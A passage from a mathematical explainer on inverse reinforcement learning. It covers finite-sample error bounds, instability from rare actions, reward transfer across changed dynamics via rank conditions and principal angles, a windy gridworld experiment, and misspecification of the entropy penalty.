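Under Shannon entropy, the KL divergence equals the average of $-\log\pi_r(a\mid s)$ over the observed behaviour, minus the observed policy's entropy, which doesn't depend on $r$. So with exact data, minimising suboptimality is the same as maximising the expected log-likelihood of the observed actions.

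With finite data the two objectives can differ. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that for a single trajectory over a finite number of steps, the suboptimality loss and $\tau$ times the negative log-likelihood differ by

$$\sum_t\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big),$$

where $V$ is the optimal value function for $r$ and the sum includes a term for the starting state. This is the agent's luck, the amount by which the states it landed in were better than expected. Luck averages to zero over all possible trajectories, but rarely over a sample. The suboptimality loss counts lucky arrivals as if the agent had aimed for them, as it did with the 60 starts in state 2. The likelihood conditions on the states and looks only at the actions.

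If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, the objectives agree on any sample because there is no luck. They also agree for rewards of the form $\tau\log\pi$, whose value function is zero, so fitting a policy directly by maximum likelihood is inverse reinforcement learning over that family of rewards. Otherwise, the choice involves a trade-off. Luck does not distort the likelihood, but the paper shows that the likelihood is generally not concave in the reward when transitions are random, so a search may stop at a poor solution, whereas the suboptimality loss remains convex.

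### From a good fit to an accurate reward

A small loss means that the estimated reward nearly explains the data. To infer that this reward is close to the true one, we need to know how strongly $f^*$ curves. If $r$ is the true reward and $\mu=\nabla f^*(r)$, the suboptimality of $\mu$ under an estimate $\hat r$ is

$$f^*(\hat r)-f^*(r)-\nabla f^*(r)\cdot(\hat r-r),$$

the height of $f^*$ at $\hat r$ above its tangent plane at $r$. Since shaping changes are invisible, the relevant distance is the length of the part of $\hat r-r$ that is perpendicular to $U$. We write it $\|\hat r-r\|_U$. A lemma in the 2024 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour states that for all rewards in a bounded family $\mathcal R$,

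$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\,\|\hat r-r\|_U^2\ \le\ \text{suboptimality}\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\kappa}\,\|\hat r-r\|_U^2.$$

The upper bound comes from the strong convexity of the penalty. If $\bar h$ has curvature at least $\kappa$ everywhere on $\mathcal M$, its conjugate $f^*$ has curvature at most $1/\kappa$, so a reward close to the true one leads to nearly optimal behaviour.

The lower bound comes from strong convexity of $f^*$ across reward classes, which holds because the gradient of $\bar h$ is Lipschitz on any closed convex set inside the relative interior of $\mathcal M$. If the strong convexity constant is $\sigma$ and the expert is $\varepsilon$-suboptimal under the estimate, the reward error is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\sigma}$. But the gradient of a steep penalty is unbounded near the boundary, so no single $\sigma$ works for all rewards, and $\sigma$ shrinks as the family of rewards grows.

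Let $R$ be the largest absolute reward in the family, $D$ the largest distance between two of its members and $\nu_{\min}$ the minimum frequency with which every policy visits every state. For Shannon entropy with $\tau<D$, the paper derives

$$\kappa=\tau\,\nu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^2,\qquad \sigma=\frac{\nu_{\min}\,e^{-2R/(\tau(1-\gamma))}}{2D\,|S|\,|A|^{\,2+1/(1-\gamma)}},$$

and for Tsallis-1/2 entropy

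$$\kappa=\frac{\tau\,\nu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^2}{2|A|},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\nu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3}{2\sqrt2\,D\,|S|\,|A|\,\big(2R/\tau+3\sqrt{|A|}\big)^3}.$$

These constants are very loose. In the running example with rewards between −1 and 1, $\nu_{\min}=\tfrac14$, $R=1$ and $D=4$, so $\kappa=\tfrac1{16}$ and $\sigma\approx1.8\times10^{-5}$. The squared distance from the zero reward to the agent's reward class is 0.966. For the suboptimality of the observed behaviour under the zero reward, the lemma gives bounds of 0.0000086 and 7.7, while the actual value is 0.131.

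Without steepness, the upper bound still holds. For any penalty, if two rewards differ by at most $b$ in every entry after the best possible shaping, the optimal behaviour for one is at most $2b$ suboptimal for the other, because the remaining difference changes every return by at most $b$. There is no lower bound, since very different rewards can make the same behaviour exactly optimal once the agent gives some action zero probability.

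### Why rare actions make the inverse map unstable

The one-state problem shows why $\sigma$ has to be small. The curvature of $f^*(y)=\log(1+e^y)$ is $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the probability of the first action. The suboptimality is 0.12 if the true gap is 0 and the estimate is 1, but only 0.00003 if the true gap is 10 and the estimate is 9, although the reward error is 1 in both cases. The rarer action has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 when the gap is 10 and 1 in 8,100 when it is 9, and only a very long record could distinguish these probabilities.

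When a reward is inferred from demonstrations, small errors in the estimated probabilities of rare actions become large errors in the reward. Raising an estimated probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the inferred log-odds by 0.04, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 changes them by 0.70. An action with a true probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 visits to a state, in which case the estimated reward gap between it and any observed action is infinite.

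The penalty affects how rare an action can become. With four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, and both the maximum absolute reward and $\tau$ equal to 1, the 2024 paper guarantees every action a probability of at least $5\times10^{-16}$ under Shannon entropy and at least $1.6\times10^{-4}$ under Tsallis-1/2. As $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows, the first bound falls exponentially, while the second falls only quadratically.

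Both figures are worst-case guarantees, and both are lower than they need to be. The proof assumes that the best action leads to the maximum entropy bonus at every later step and the worst action to none. But the agent can collect the full bonus from any state by randomising uniformly, so the bonus cancels when we compare two actions, and their values differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)=20$. This raises the guarantees to about $7\times10^{-10}$ for Shannon entropy and 0.002 for Tsallis-1/2. An environment attains both if three actions lead to a state that gives reward 1 forever and the fourth leads to a state that gives reward −1 forever. The two penalties therefore do differ in the worst case, but by less than the published bounds suggest.

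The gradient of Tsallis-1/2 entropy involves $1/\sqrt p$, so the same change in an action's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 moves the inferred reward gap by 2.9. Tsallis-1/2 entropy is therefore no more stable at a given probability, but it has an advantage because the same rewards never produce such rare actions.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes fitting the policy with any standard classifier, then solving the linear equation from the previous section to impose the chosen convention. This avoids solving the forward problem repeatedly, but the theory requires every action to have positive probability and $\log\pi$ to be bounded. The paper reports that an earlier method, which relies on a regression for one anchor action, performs worse when that action is rare. The new method is more stable in those experiments because it can share information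 across actions.

### How many demonstrations are enough

The 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives an explicit sample size. The true reward must be a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, and no feature may exceed $R$ in absolute value. If the analyst has

$$n=\Big\lceil\frac{32R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2d}{\delta}\Big\rceil\ \text{trajectories, recorded up to time}\ \Big\lceil\frac{\log(\varepsilon/8R)}{\log\gamma}\Big\rceil,$$

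then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the optimal behaviour for the estimated reward is at most $\varepsilon$ suboptimal under the true one.

With this much data, Hoeffding's inequality (a bound on the error of averages of bounded quantities) limits the sampling error in every feature average to $\varepsilon/4$, and truncation adds at most $\varepsilon/8$. The difference between $r\cdot\mu$ and $r\cdot\hat\mu$ is then below $\varepsilon/2$ for every reward in the family. The estimated reward minimises a loss that is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the exact one everywhere, so its exact loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, which is zero. This bounds the expert's suboptimality under the estimated reward. Applying the same comparison to the matching problem gives the theorem's statement, with the roles of the two rewards exchanged.

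For 36 features of size 1, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires 23,272 trajectories. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 requires a hundred times as many. With Shannon entropy, the theorem also bounds the L1 distance between the recovered and true policies, averaged over the expert's visits. The bound is $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\tau}$, which is 0.45 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\tau=1$, on a scale where 2 means complete disagreement.

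The theorem alone controls only behaviour. Combining it with the lemma's lower bound also controls the reward, but requires an impractical number of trajectories. In the two-state world, with one feature per state-action pair, guaranteeing a reward error of at most 0.1 would take about $5\times10^{15}$ trajectories. By contrast, when the odds are 3 to 1, about 530 visits to a state reduce the standard error of its log-odds to 0.1. Most of the difference comes from the worst-case constant $\sigma$, but some comes from the rate, because $\varepsilon$ falls only as $1/\sqrt n$ in this argument.

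### Faster rates

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* improves the rate to $1/n$. Its setting is the one described earlier, with a finite number of steps and Shannon entropy of known strength $\tau$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make these assumptions:

- The reward is $\theta\cdot\phi_t(s,a)$ for known, bounded features, and $\theta$ lies in a ball of known radius.
- The trajectories are independent, and the analyst can compute the optimal return for any $\theta$.
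- The Hessian $H$ of the optimal return at the best-fitting parameter $\theta_\star$ has a smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_\star>0$. This is the identifiability test for features described earlier.
- The number of trajectories exceeds a threshold, which grows as $\lambda_\star$ or $\tau$ shrinks. A second version of the theorem removes the threshold in exchange for larger constants.

The theorem doesn't need a minimum visit frequency for every state, and the expert need not be optimal for any reward in the family. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to constant factors,

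$$(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)^\top H(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)\ \lesssim\ \frac{d_\star\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{B^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{\lambda_\star n^2},$$

where $B$ bounds the total features along a trajectory and $d_\star$ is an effective number of parameters. If the expert is optimal for some reward in the family, the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and those of the recovered policy is at most $1/\tau$ times the right-hand side, again up to constants. Halving this divergence therefore takes about twice the data, where the older rate needed four times as much.

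The improvement comes from the curvature of the loss. Sampling changes the loss only by a linear term, $\theta$ times the error in the average features, and this error is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The earlier argument uses only this bound. But near its minimum the loss is approximately quadratic, so a linear disturbance of size $1/\sqrt n$ moves the minimiser by a similar amount and raises the exact loss by only the square of that, $1/n$. This requires that the curvature not change too quickly around $\theta_\star$, which the paper proves by bounding the third derivative of the optimal return by a multiple of the second.

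The bound weights the parameter error by $H$, which hides the instability caused by rare actions. In the one-state problem with a single choice per trajectory and $\tau=1$, the weighted squared error is about $1/n$ whatever the gap is. But $H=x(1-x)$, so even with the faster rate, the unweighted squared error is about $1/(n\,x(1-x))$, which grows as either action becomes rarer. With 1,000 recorded choices, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.07 when the true gap is $\log3$ and about 0.39 when it is 5.

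No estimator can improve on this rate in general. The paper proves that for any estimator, some parameter in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of a given one makes the weighted squared error at least a constant times $\tau d/n$ with probability at least one half, where $d$ is the number of features. When the dynamics are deterministic and the family contains the expert's reward, $d_\star=\tau d$, so the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors.

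Random dynamics can make $d_\star$ larger, because random transitions add to the variance of the feature totals without adding information about the agent's choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximum likelihood to avoid this problem, but the optimisation is then no longer convex. They leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable under random dynamics, even with finitely many states and actions.

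## Using the reward when the dynamics change

The error bounds so far measure the distance between reward classes. A class consists of rewards that differ by a shaping term $(E-\gamma P)\eta$, which depends on the transition law $P$. When $P$ changes, the subspace $U$ changes too, so two rewards that were interchangeable in the old environment can lead to different behaviour in the new one. This matters because transfer to new environments is the usual reason for inferring a reward instead of copying the policy.

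### Swapping the two actions

Suppose the two actions in the running example swap effects, so that "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" keeps it where it is. The potentials $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ now produce different reward changes.

| State and action | Shaping term, original dynamics | Shaping term, swapped dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | $\tfrac12\eta_1$ | $\eta_1-\tfrac12\eta_2$ |
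| 1, move | $\eta_1-\tfrac12\eta_2$ | $\tfrac12\eta_1$ |
| 2, stay | $\tfrac12\eta_2$ | $\eta_2-\tfrac12\eta_1$ |
| 2, move | $\eta_2-\tfrac12\eta_1$ | $\tfrac12\eta_2$ |

Suppose the agent's true reward is the state reward, $2\log3$ for every step that begins in state 2. This reward doesn't depend on the action, and from each state the agent can still choose either state as its next one. The agent therefore still goes to state 2 with probability $\tfrac34$, now by choosing "stay" in state 1 and "move" in state 2.

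The reward $\log\pi$ explained the original behaviour equally well, but an agent with this reward follows the old policy in any environment. It chooses "move" in state 1 and "stay" in state 2, each with probability $\tfrac34$, and both actions now lead to state 1. It therefore spends only $\tfrac38$ of its time in state 2, while an agent with the true reward would spend $\tfrac58$ there. The penalty is the same for both agents, so the loss under the true reward is $\tfrac14\cdot2\log3=\tfrac12\log3\approx0.549$.

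Other members of the class make other predictions. Let $c=V_2-V_1$ be the difference between the two states' values under some reward that explains the original behaviour. In the original environment, the log-odds of heading for state 2 are $\log3$. The discounted future contributes $c/2$ of this, so the immediate reward for the action that leads to state 2 must exceed the other action's reward by $\log3-c/2$. After the swap, that advantage belongs to the action that leads to state 1. The new Bellman equations again give a value difference of $c$, so the log-odds of heading for state 2 become

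$$\frac c2-\Big(\log3-\frac c2\Big)=c-\log3.$$

The original behaviour puts no limit on $c$, so it is compatible with every probability between 0 and 1 of heading for state 2 in the new environment. The table applies the formula to the conventions from the section on choosing a reward.

| Reward | $c$ | Heads for 2 after the swap | Loss under the state reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reward | $2\log3$ | 75% | 0 |
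| Moving earns 0 | $\tfrac23\log3$ | 41% | 0.260 |
| Smallest weighted squares | $0.4\log3$ | 34% | 0.370 |
| Zero values | 0 | 25% | 0.549 |
| Staying earns 0 | $-2\log3$ | 4% | 1.193 |

The agent's behaviour after the swap also depends on how the analyst defines the reward. If the reward of $\log3$ for each step toward state 2 is defined as a list of numbers for state-action pairs, it equals $\log\pi$ plus the constant $\log4$ and fails after the swap in the same way. An analyst could instead make the reward a function of the next state, giving $\log3$ for *arriving* in state 2. The two definitions agree in the original environment, so demonstrations from that environment cannot be used to distinguish them. After the swap, the second definition rewards the other action in each state, and the agent heads for state 2 with probability $\tfrac34$, as it should. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour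 warn that, because of this extra freedom in defining the reward, their theorem on transfer, described next, does not extend directly to rewards that depend on the next state.

### Exact transfer needs the reward up to a constant

A constant is a shaping term under every transition law, so adding one is always safe. In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that nothing else is safe if the reward has to work in all nearby environments. They say that inverse reinforcement learning generalises to a set of environments if all the rewards recovered from the original one lead to the same optimal occupancy measure in each environment in the set. Their theorem assumes the following:

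- The penalty is strictly convex and steep.
- The expert is optimal for some reward in the analyst's family, and the analyst knows the expert's occupancy measure exactly.
- Slater's condition holds in the original environment. The natural reading is that some occupancy measure is positive everywhere and keeps every safety cost strictly below its limit.

The recovered rewards generalise to all environments whose transition law lies in a given neighbourhood of the original, whatever the limits on the safety costs, if and only if each recovered reward equals the expert's reward plus a constant. This holds however small the neighbourhood is.

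One direction is immediate because constants never affect behaviour. For the other, the paper shows that every neighbourhood contains two transition laws such that only the expert's reward plus a constant transfers to both. Without safety constraints, a shorter argument also works. Suppose a recovered reward differs from the true one by a non-constant shaping term $d=(E-\gamma P_0)\eta$. Then $\eta$ isn't constant either, so we can pick one state-action pair and shift a little of its transition probability towards a state where $\eta$ differs from its expected next value for that pair. If $d$ were still a shaping term, it would have some potential $\eta'$. Each state has at least one action whose transitions are unchanged, and those actions alone give a linear system with a unique solution, so $\eta'=\eta$. But $\eta$ no longer produces $d$ at the altered pair. So $d$ is no longer a shaping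 term, and under a steep penalty the two rewards lead to different behaviour.

With more than one state, $U$ has a higher dimension than the space of constants, so observing one expert never meets the theorem's requirement if every reward function is allowed. Restricting the rewards, for instance to state-only rewards, can help, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction. In the example, this restriction forces $c=2\log3$, which gives the right prediction after the swap. The alternative is to observe the agent in a second environment.

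### Two experts with the same reward

Suppose two experts share a reward but act under different transition laws $P_0$ and $P_1$. The first expert's behaviour determines the reward up to $U_{P_0}$ and the second's up to $U_{P_1}$. An analyst who knows both policies exactly is left with the ambiguity that the two subspaces have in common. That is just the constants if

$$U_{P_0}\cap U_{P_1}=\text{the constant rewards}.$$

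Cao and colleagues introduced this requirement in 2021 as a condition on pairs of value functions and called such environments value-distinguishing. If $v^0-\gamma P_0v^0$ equals $v^1-\gamma P_1v^1$ for every state and action, at least one of $v^0$ and $v^1$ must be constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is hard to verify as stated, and that Cao and colleagues did not check it in their own experiments. They replaced it with an equivalent condition that any linear algebra package can test:

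$$\operatorname{rank}\,[E-\gamma P_0,\ \ E-\gamma P_1]=2|S|-1.$$

Each half of the matrix has rank $|S|$. Both column spaces contain the constant vectors, so the matrix has rank at most $2|S|-1$, and its rank is lower if the two spaces share any other vectors. For experts under Shannon entropy, rank $2|S|-1$ is necessary and sufficient for recovering the reward up to a constant.

For the original and swapped dynamics, the matrix is

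$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0&1&-\tfrac12\\ 1&-\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ 0&\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\\ -\tfrac12&1&0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

with rows in the order of the earlier table. The first two columns add up to the constant vector $\tfrac12$, and so do the last two, so the rank is at most 3. To get the first column from the last two, the bottom row requires a coefficient of $-1$ on the fourth column and the second row requires 2 on the third. The top row would then be $2\tfrac12$ instead of $\tfrac12$. The rank is therefore exactly 3, and the condition holds.

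The analyst can also solve for the missing values. Equating the two experts' formulas for the reward gives

$$(E-\gamma P_0)v^0-(E-\gamma P_1)v^1=\tau\big(\log\pi^1-\log\pi^0\big).$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $\log3$ times $(1,-1,-1,1)$. Setting both value functions to 0 in state 1 and $c$ in state 2 makes the left-hand side $\tfrac c2$ times the same vector. Hence $c=2\log3$, which selects the state reward plus an arbitrary constant. A single observation from the swapped world removes all the uncertainty in the previous table.

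The discount factor enters $U$ in the same way as the transition law, so the second expert can instead differ only in its discount factor. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors suffice under the same condition that makes a state-only reward unique, which is that the only functions of the state whose expected next value never depends on the action are constants. The two-state world satisfies this condition, so a second expert with $\gamma=0$ would determine the reward up to a constant.

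Analysts with more experts can stack further blocks into the matrix. They can also combine a second expert with a restricted family of rewards, and then it is enough that the two shaping subspaces share no non-constant reward in the family's span.

No number of experts is enough if the state includes an exogenous variable, which evolves on its own, like day and night in the earlier example. Rolland and colleagues mention the weather, stock market movements and customer demand. A bonus for rainy days is a shaping term in every environment where the agent can't influence the rain, even if it rains more in some of them. This ambiguity does no harm as long as the agent can't affect the weather, but it would matter for an agent that could seed clouds.

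The rain example also shows that the analyst may not need to identify the reward up to a constant. If the aim is to predict behaviour in one environment $P$, any ambiguity left by the two experts does not affect the prediction when $U_{P_0}\cap U_{P_1}$ lies inside $U_P$. Rolland and colleagues also study this weaker goal.

### Why the rank condition fails with approximate data

An arbitrarily small change in a matrix's entries can change its rank, so Rolland and colleagues warn that testing the rank on estimated transition matrices can mislead. As an extreme case, suppose both experts act in the same environment, and the analyst estimates its transition law separately from each expert's records. Sampling noise will make the two estimates differ slightly, so the estimated matrix will almost always pass the test, even though the second expert has added no information about the reward.

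The problem remains even if the analyst knows both transition laws exactly, because finite demonstrations give only approximate policies. In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed an example in which the recovered reward is as wrong as it could be even though the rank condition holds. The example has states 0 and 1 and actions 0 and 1. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, the discount factor is 0.9, and the penalty is Shannon entropy with $\tau=1$. The true reward is 1 for every step that begins in state 1.

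In the first expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. This expert has no influence over the next state, so it chooses each action equally often. In the second environment, the probability is 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises it to $0.25+\beta$. If $\beta$ is small, the second expert has little influence and also chooses each action almost equally often.

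Suppose the analyst recovers the *negative* of the true reward. The first expert is exactly optimal for it, since an agent without influence acts the same way whether state 1 is rewarded or penalised. The second expert is nearly optimal. Its suboptimality under the negated reward is about 0.0013 with $\beta=0.1$ and about 0.00001 with $\beta=0.01$. The rank condition holds for every $\beta>0$, so the analyst could detect the mistake from the exact policies, but could easily miss it with a finite sample.

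The error becomes obvious in an environment where the agent has real influence. Let action 0 in state 0 keep the agent there, and let every other choice lead to state 1. An agent that optimises the negated reward picks action 0 in state 0 about 96% of the time, compared with 21% for an agent with the true reward. The paper reports a loss of about 4.81. That figure is a discounted sum, and in the normalised units used here it is 0.481. (The paper's printed formula places the exceptional action in state 1 instead of state 0, which would give a loss of about 1.14. The published number matches the environment described here.)

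The difference between the true and negated rewards is a shaping term in the first environment and very close to one in the second. The two shaping subspaces share only the constants, as the rank condition requires, but they are almost parallel. When two lines are nearly parallel, a small error in either can move their crossing point a long way.

### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with the angles between the subspaces. For two subspaces $\mathcal V$ and $\mathcal W$ of the same dimension, the first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors that are perpendicular to the ones already chosen, and so on:

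$$\cos\theta_i=\max_{v\in\mathcal V,\ w\in\mathcal W}\ v\cdot w\quad\text{with }\|v\|_2=\|w\|_2=1,\ \ v\perp v_1,\dots,v_{i-1},\ \ w\perp w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},$$

where $v_j$ and $w_j$ are the vectors that attain the $j$-th angle. To compute the angles for two transition laws, find orthonormal bases for the columns of $E-\gamma P_0$ and $E-\gamma P_1$, and multiply the transpose of one basis matrix by the other. The singular values of the product are the cosines.

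The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants. The second angle is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. Unlike the rank, it changes continuously with the transition laws, so a small error in estimating them causes only a small error in its sine.

In the two-state world, each subspace has one direction left after we remove the constants. The potentials $\eta_1=-1$ and $\eta_2=1$ give a vector proportional to $(-1,-3,1,3)$ under the original dynamics and $(-3,-1,3,1)$ under the swapped ones. These two vectors have inner product 12 and each has squared length 20, so $\cos\theta_2=12/20=0.6$ and the angle is about 53 degrees. In the example with the negated reward, the angle between the two experts' environments is only 3.8 degrees at $\beta=0.1$.

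Similar transition laws always have small angles between them. The 2024 paper proves that the sine of the largest angle is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{|A|}}\ \|P_0-P_1\|,$$

with the difference measured in the spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector). The converse is false. If the agent moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in another, regardless of its state and action, the two laws are far apart. But their shaping subspaces are identical, because the change shifts the expected next potential by the same amount for every state and action, and this only adds a constant to the reward. An analyst looking for an informative second environment should therefore compare the subspaces and not the transition probabilities themselves.

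### Guarantees for learning and for transfer

With approximate data, the realistic goal is near-optimal behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a recovered reward $\hat r$ *ε-transferable* to a set of environments if, in each of them, the optimal behaviour for $\hat r$ is at most $\varepsilon$-suboptimal under the true reward. They prove one theorem for two experts and another for a single expert, both assuming a steep penalty, a minimum visit frequency $\nu_{\min}$ for every state, and the curvature conditions with constants $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ from the section on estimation.

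If the two experts are each at most $\hat\varepsilon$-suboptimal under $\hat r$, and $\theta_2$ is positive, then $\hat r$ transfers to *every* transition law with a loss of at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\kappa\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

The proof starts from the lower bound that relates suboptimality to reward error, which places $\hat r$ within $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}$ of the true reward in each environment, up to that environment's shaping terms. With the constants removed, we can picture each expert's data as confining the reward to a tube around a line through the true reward. The two lines point along the two shaping subspaces and cross at the angle $\theta_2$. The farthest point in both tubes is $1/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ times the tube's radius from the true reward. This bounds the reward error up to a constant. The error up to shaping in any new environment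 can't be larger, since every shaping subspace contains the constants. The upper bound from the same lemma then converts the reward error into a loss.

In a larger world, each subspace has many directions, and the theorem uses the second angle because it belongs to the pair of non-constant directions that are hardest to tell apart. With more than two experts, one can apply the theorem to the pair with the largest second angle, although according to the paper this may waste much of the information.

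With a single expert, the guarantee is local. If the expert is at most $\hat\varepsilon$-suboptimal under $\hat r$ in environment $P_0$, the loss in a new environment $P$ is at most

$$\varepsilon_P=\frac2\kappa\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\ D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P_0,P)\Big\},$$

where $D$ is again the diameter of the reward family and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle. The reasoning is similar. The data determine the reward well except along $U_{P_0}$, where the error may be as large as $D$. If the subspace tilts by a small angle, only a small part of that error becomes visible in the new environment. The largest angle matters here because the unknown error may point along the direction that tilts the most. This result is compatible with the 2023 theorem, which ruled out *exact* transfer to any neighbourhood.

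The two results favour opposite kinds of environment, as a variant of the running example shows. Suppose the two actions swap effects with probability $\beta$ at each step, so that $\beta=0$ is the original world and $\beta=1$ is the full swap. The third column of the table gives the loss of an agent that reuses $\log\pi$ from the original world in the new one. The last column gives the factor $1/\sin(\theta_2/2)$, which applies if the analyst observes experts in both worlds.

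| Chance of a swap, $\beta$ | Second angle | Loss from using $\log\pi$ | Factor on the reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5° | 0.00005 | 249 |
| 0.1 | 4.8° | 0.0047 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.131 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 53.1° | 0.549 | 2.2 |

At $\beta=0.01$, even a badly chosen reward transfers almost perfectly, but observing an expert at this $\beta$ reveals very little about which reward is right. At $\beta=1$, using the wrong reward greatly reduces performance, and observing a second expert is very informative.

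Both theorems give sufficient conditions for the worst case, and their bounds are very loose in this example. With perfect data and $\beta=0.1$, the single-expert bound allows a loss of 1.3, even if the family has only the diameter needed to contain the state reward and $\log\pi$ up to constants. The actual loss is 0.0047.

The two-expert bound is looser still. For rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, with $\tau=1$ and experts observed in the original and swapped worlds, it permits a loss of about 2.2 million times $\hat\varepsilon$. The sample-size bound for the multi-expert algorithm requires about $8\times10^{17}$ trajectories from each expert to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 in every environment with 95% confidence.

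The multiplier grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$ for Shannon entropy, but only as the fifth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ for Tsallis-1/2 entropy. For both penalties it grows as $\tau$ shrinks, since nearly deterministic experts reveal less about their rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open which conditions are *necessary* for transfer, so a small angle or a huge bound does not show that a reward will transfer badly. They expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain without steepness, because the lower bound on suboptimality then fails.

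### The windy gridworld

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of the angle in a grid of 36 cells with four actions. With probability $1-\beta$ the agent moves to the intended cell, and with probability $\beta$ wind pushes it one step further. Two experts share a reward and a wind strength, but the wind blows north for one and east for the other. At a strength of 0.01 the two environments are almost identical, and the second principal angle between them increases as the wind gets stronger.

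The experiment used wind strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and 1,000 to 1,000,000 demonstrations from each expert, each 100 steps long. The penalty was Shannon entropy with $\tau=0.3$. The true reward assigned 1 or −1 to each of ten randomly chosen state-action pairs. The learning algorithm was the gradient method from the section on estimation, applied to the sum of the two experts' gradients, each computed in that expert's own environment. The recovered rewards were then tested in a world with a full-strength south wind, and in a windless world where each action had the effect of another, such as "right" moving the agent down.

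More demonstrations and a larger angle each brought the recovered reward closer to the true one, up to a constant. The loss in the two test worlds also fell as the angle grew, especially in the world with shifted actions. That world is a four-action version of the swap in the running example, where the reward attached to an action's name misleads the agent most. The results are medians over ten repetitions, but the main text describes these as ten draws of expert data and the appendix as ten random expert rewards.

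Wind strength changes both the angle and the experts' behaviour, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the angle. The strong-wind experts' worlds resemble the one with the strong south wind, but this is probably not the only reason their rewards transferred better, because they also transferred better to the world with shifted actions, which has no wind.

The authors found that when the angle was small, the result depended heavily on the random initial reward. The geometry probably explains this, since a search with one expert never moves along the shaping subspace, and a search with two experts in nearly identical environments barely moves along the nearly shared directions. Even 30,000 steps may therefore leave much of the initial error. The experiments also needed many demonstrations, which the authors attribute to overfitting the experts' recorded frequencies. They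 suggest reducing this problem by using a smaller family of rewards.

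## When the assumed regulariser or the optimality assumption is wrong

The guarantees for estimation and transfer assume that the agent optimises exactly and that the analyst knows the agent's discount factor, its penalty and the penalty's strength $\tau$. One agent's behaviour in one environment can't confirm any of these assumptions, because the regularised model can explain almost any such behaviour.

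### Every fully mixed policy has a reward

Let $h$ be any steep penalty, and let $\pi$ be any policy that gives every action positive probability. Take the gradient of the penalty, $\nabla\bar h(\mu)$, as the reward $r$. If the agent uses some other action distribution $p$ in state $s$, its reward minus its penalty there is

$$\sum_a p(a)\,r(s,a)-h(p)=h(\pi_s)+\nabla h(\pi_s)\cdot(p-\pi_s)-h(p)\ \le\ 0,$$

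because a convex function never falls below its tangent plane. For $p=\pi_s$ the two sides are equal, so $\pi$ attains the maximum of zero at every step and is optimal under any transition law and discount factor.

An analyst who assumes Shannon entropy will find a reward that fits perfectly even if the agent really has a Tsallis penalty, or follows a fixed habit and wants nothing, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model.

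Every fully mixed policy also fits a rival model, Boltzmann rationality, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In this model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the ordinary optimal action value, without a penalty. The two models can still attribute different rewards to the same behaviour, because the same rewards can produce different behaviour under each. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, makes one more choice inside, and then stops. Room A offers two options worth 1 each. Room B offers one worth 1.5 and one worth −10. A Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta=1$ is more likely to enter room B, since the best option there is worth more. An agent with an entropy penalty of strength 1 values room A at $1+\log2\approx1.69$ and room B at 1.50, so it is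 more likely to enter room A.

Some observations count against the model. Under a steep penalty, no reward explains an action that the agent takes with probability zero. A restricted family of rewards may also contain none that fits the behaviour. The model also doesn't fit an agent whose choices in a state depend on its history, unless the analyst adds that history to the state.

### The strength and shape of the penalty

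In the two-state example, the state-based reward that explains the agent's behaviour is $2\log3\approx2.20$ under Shannon entropy with $\tau=1$. It falls to 1.69 under Tsallis-1/2 entropy and doubles to 4.39 under Shannon entropy with $\tau=2$.

A wrong $\tau$ is the mildest of these errors. It multiplies the penalty by a constant, which multiplies every reward that explains the behaviour by the same constant, so the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. If the analyst also uses the wrong $\tau$ to predict behaviour in a new environment, the two errors cancel exactly. The error matters when the analyst compares the reward with something outside the model, such as a payment or another agent's reward.

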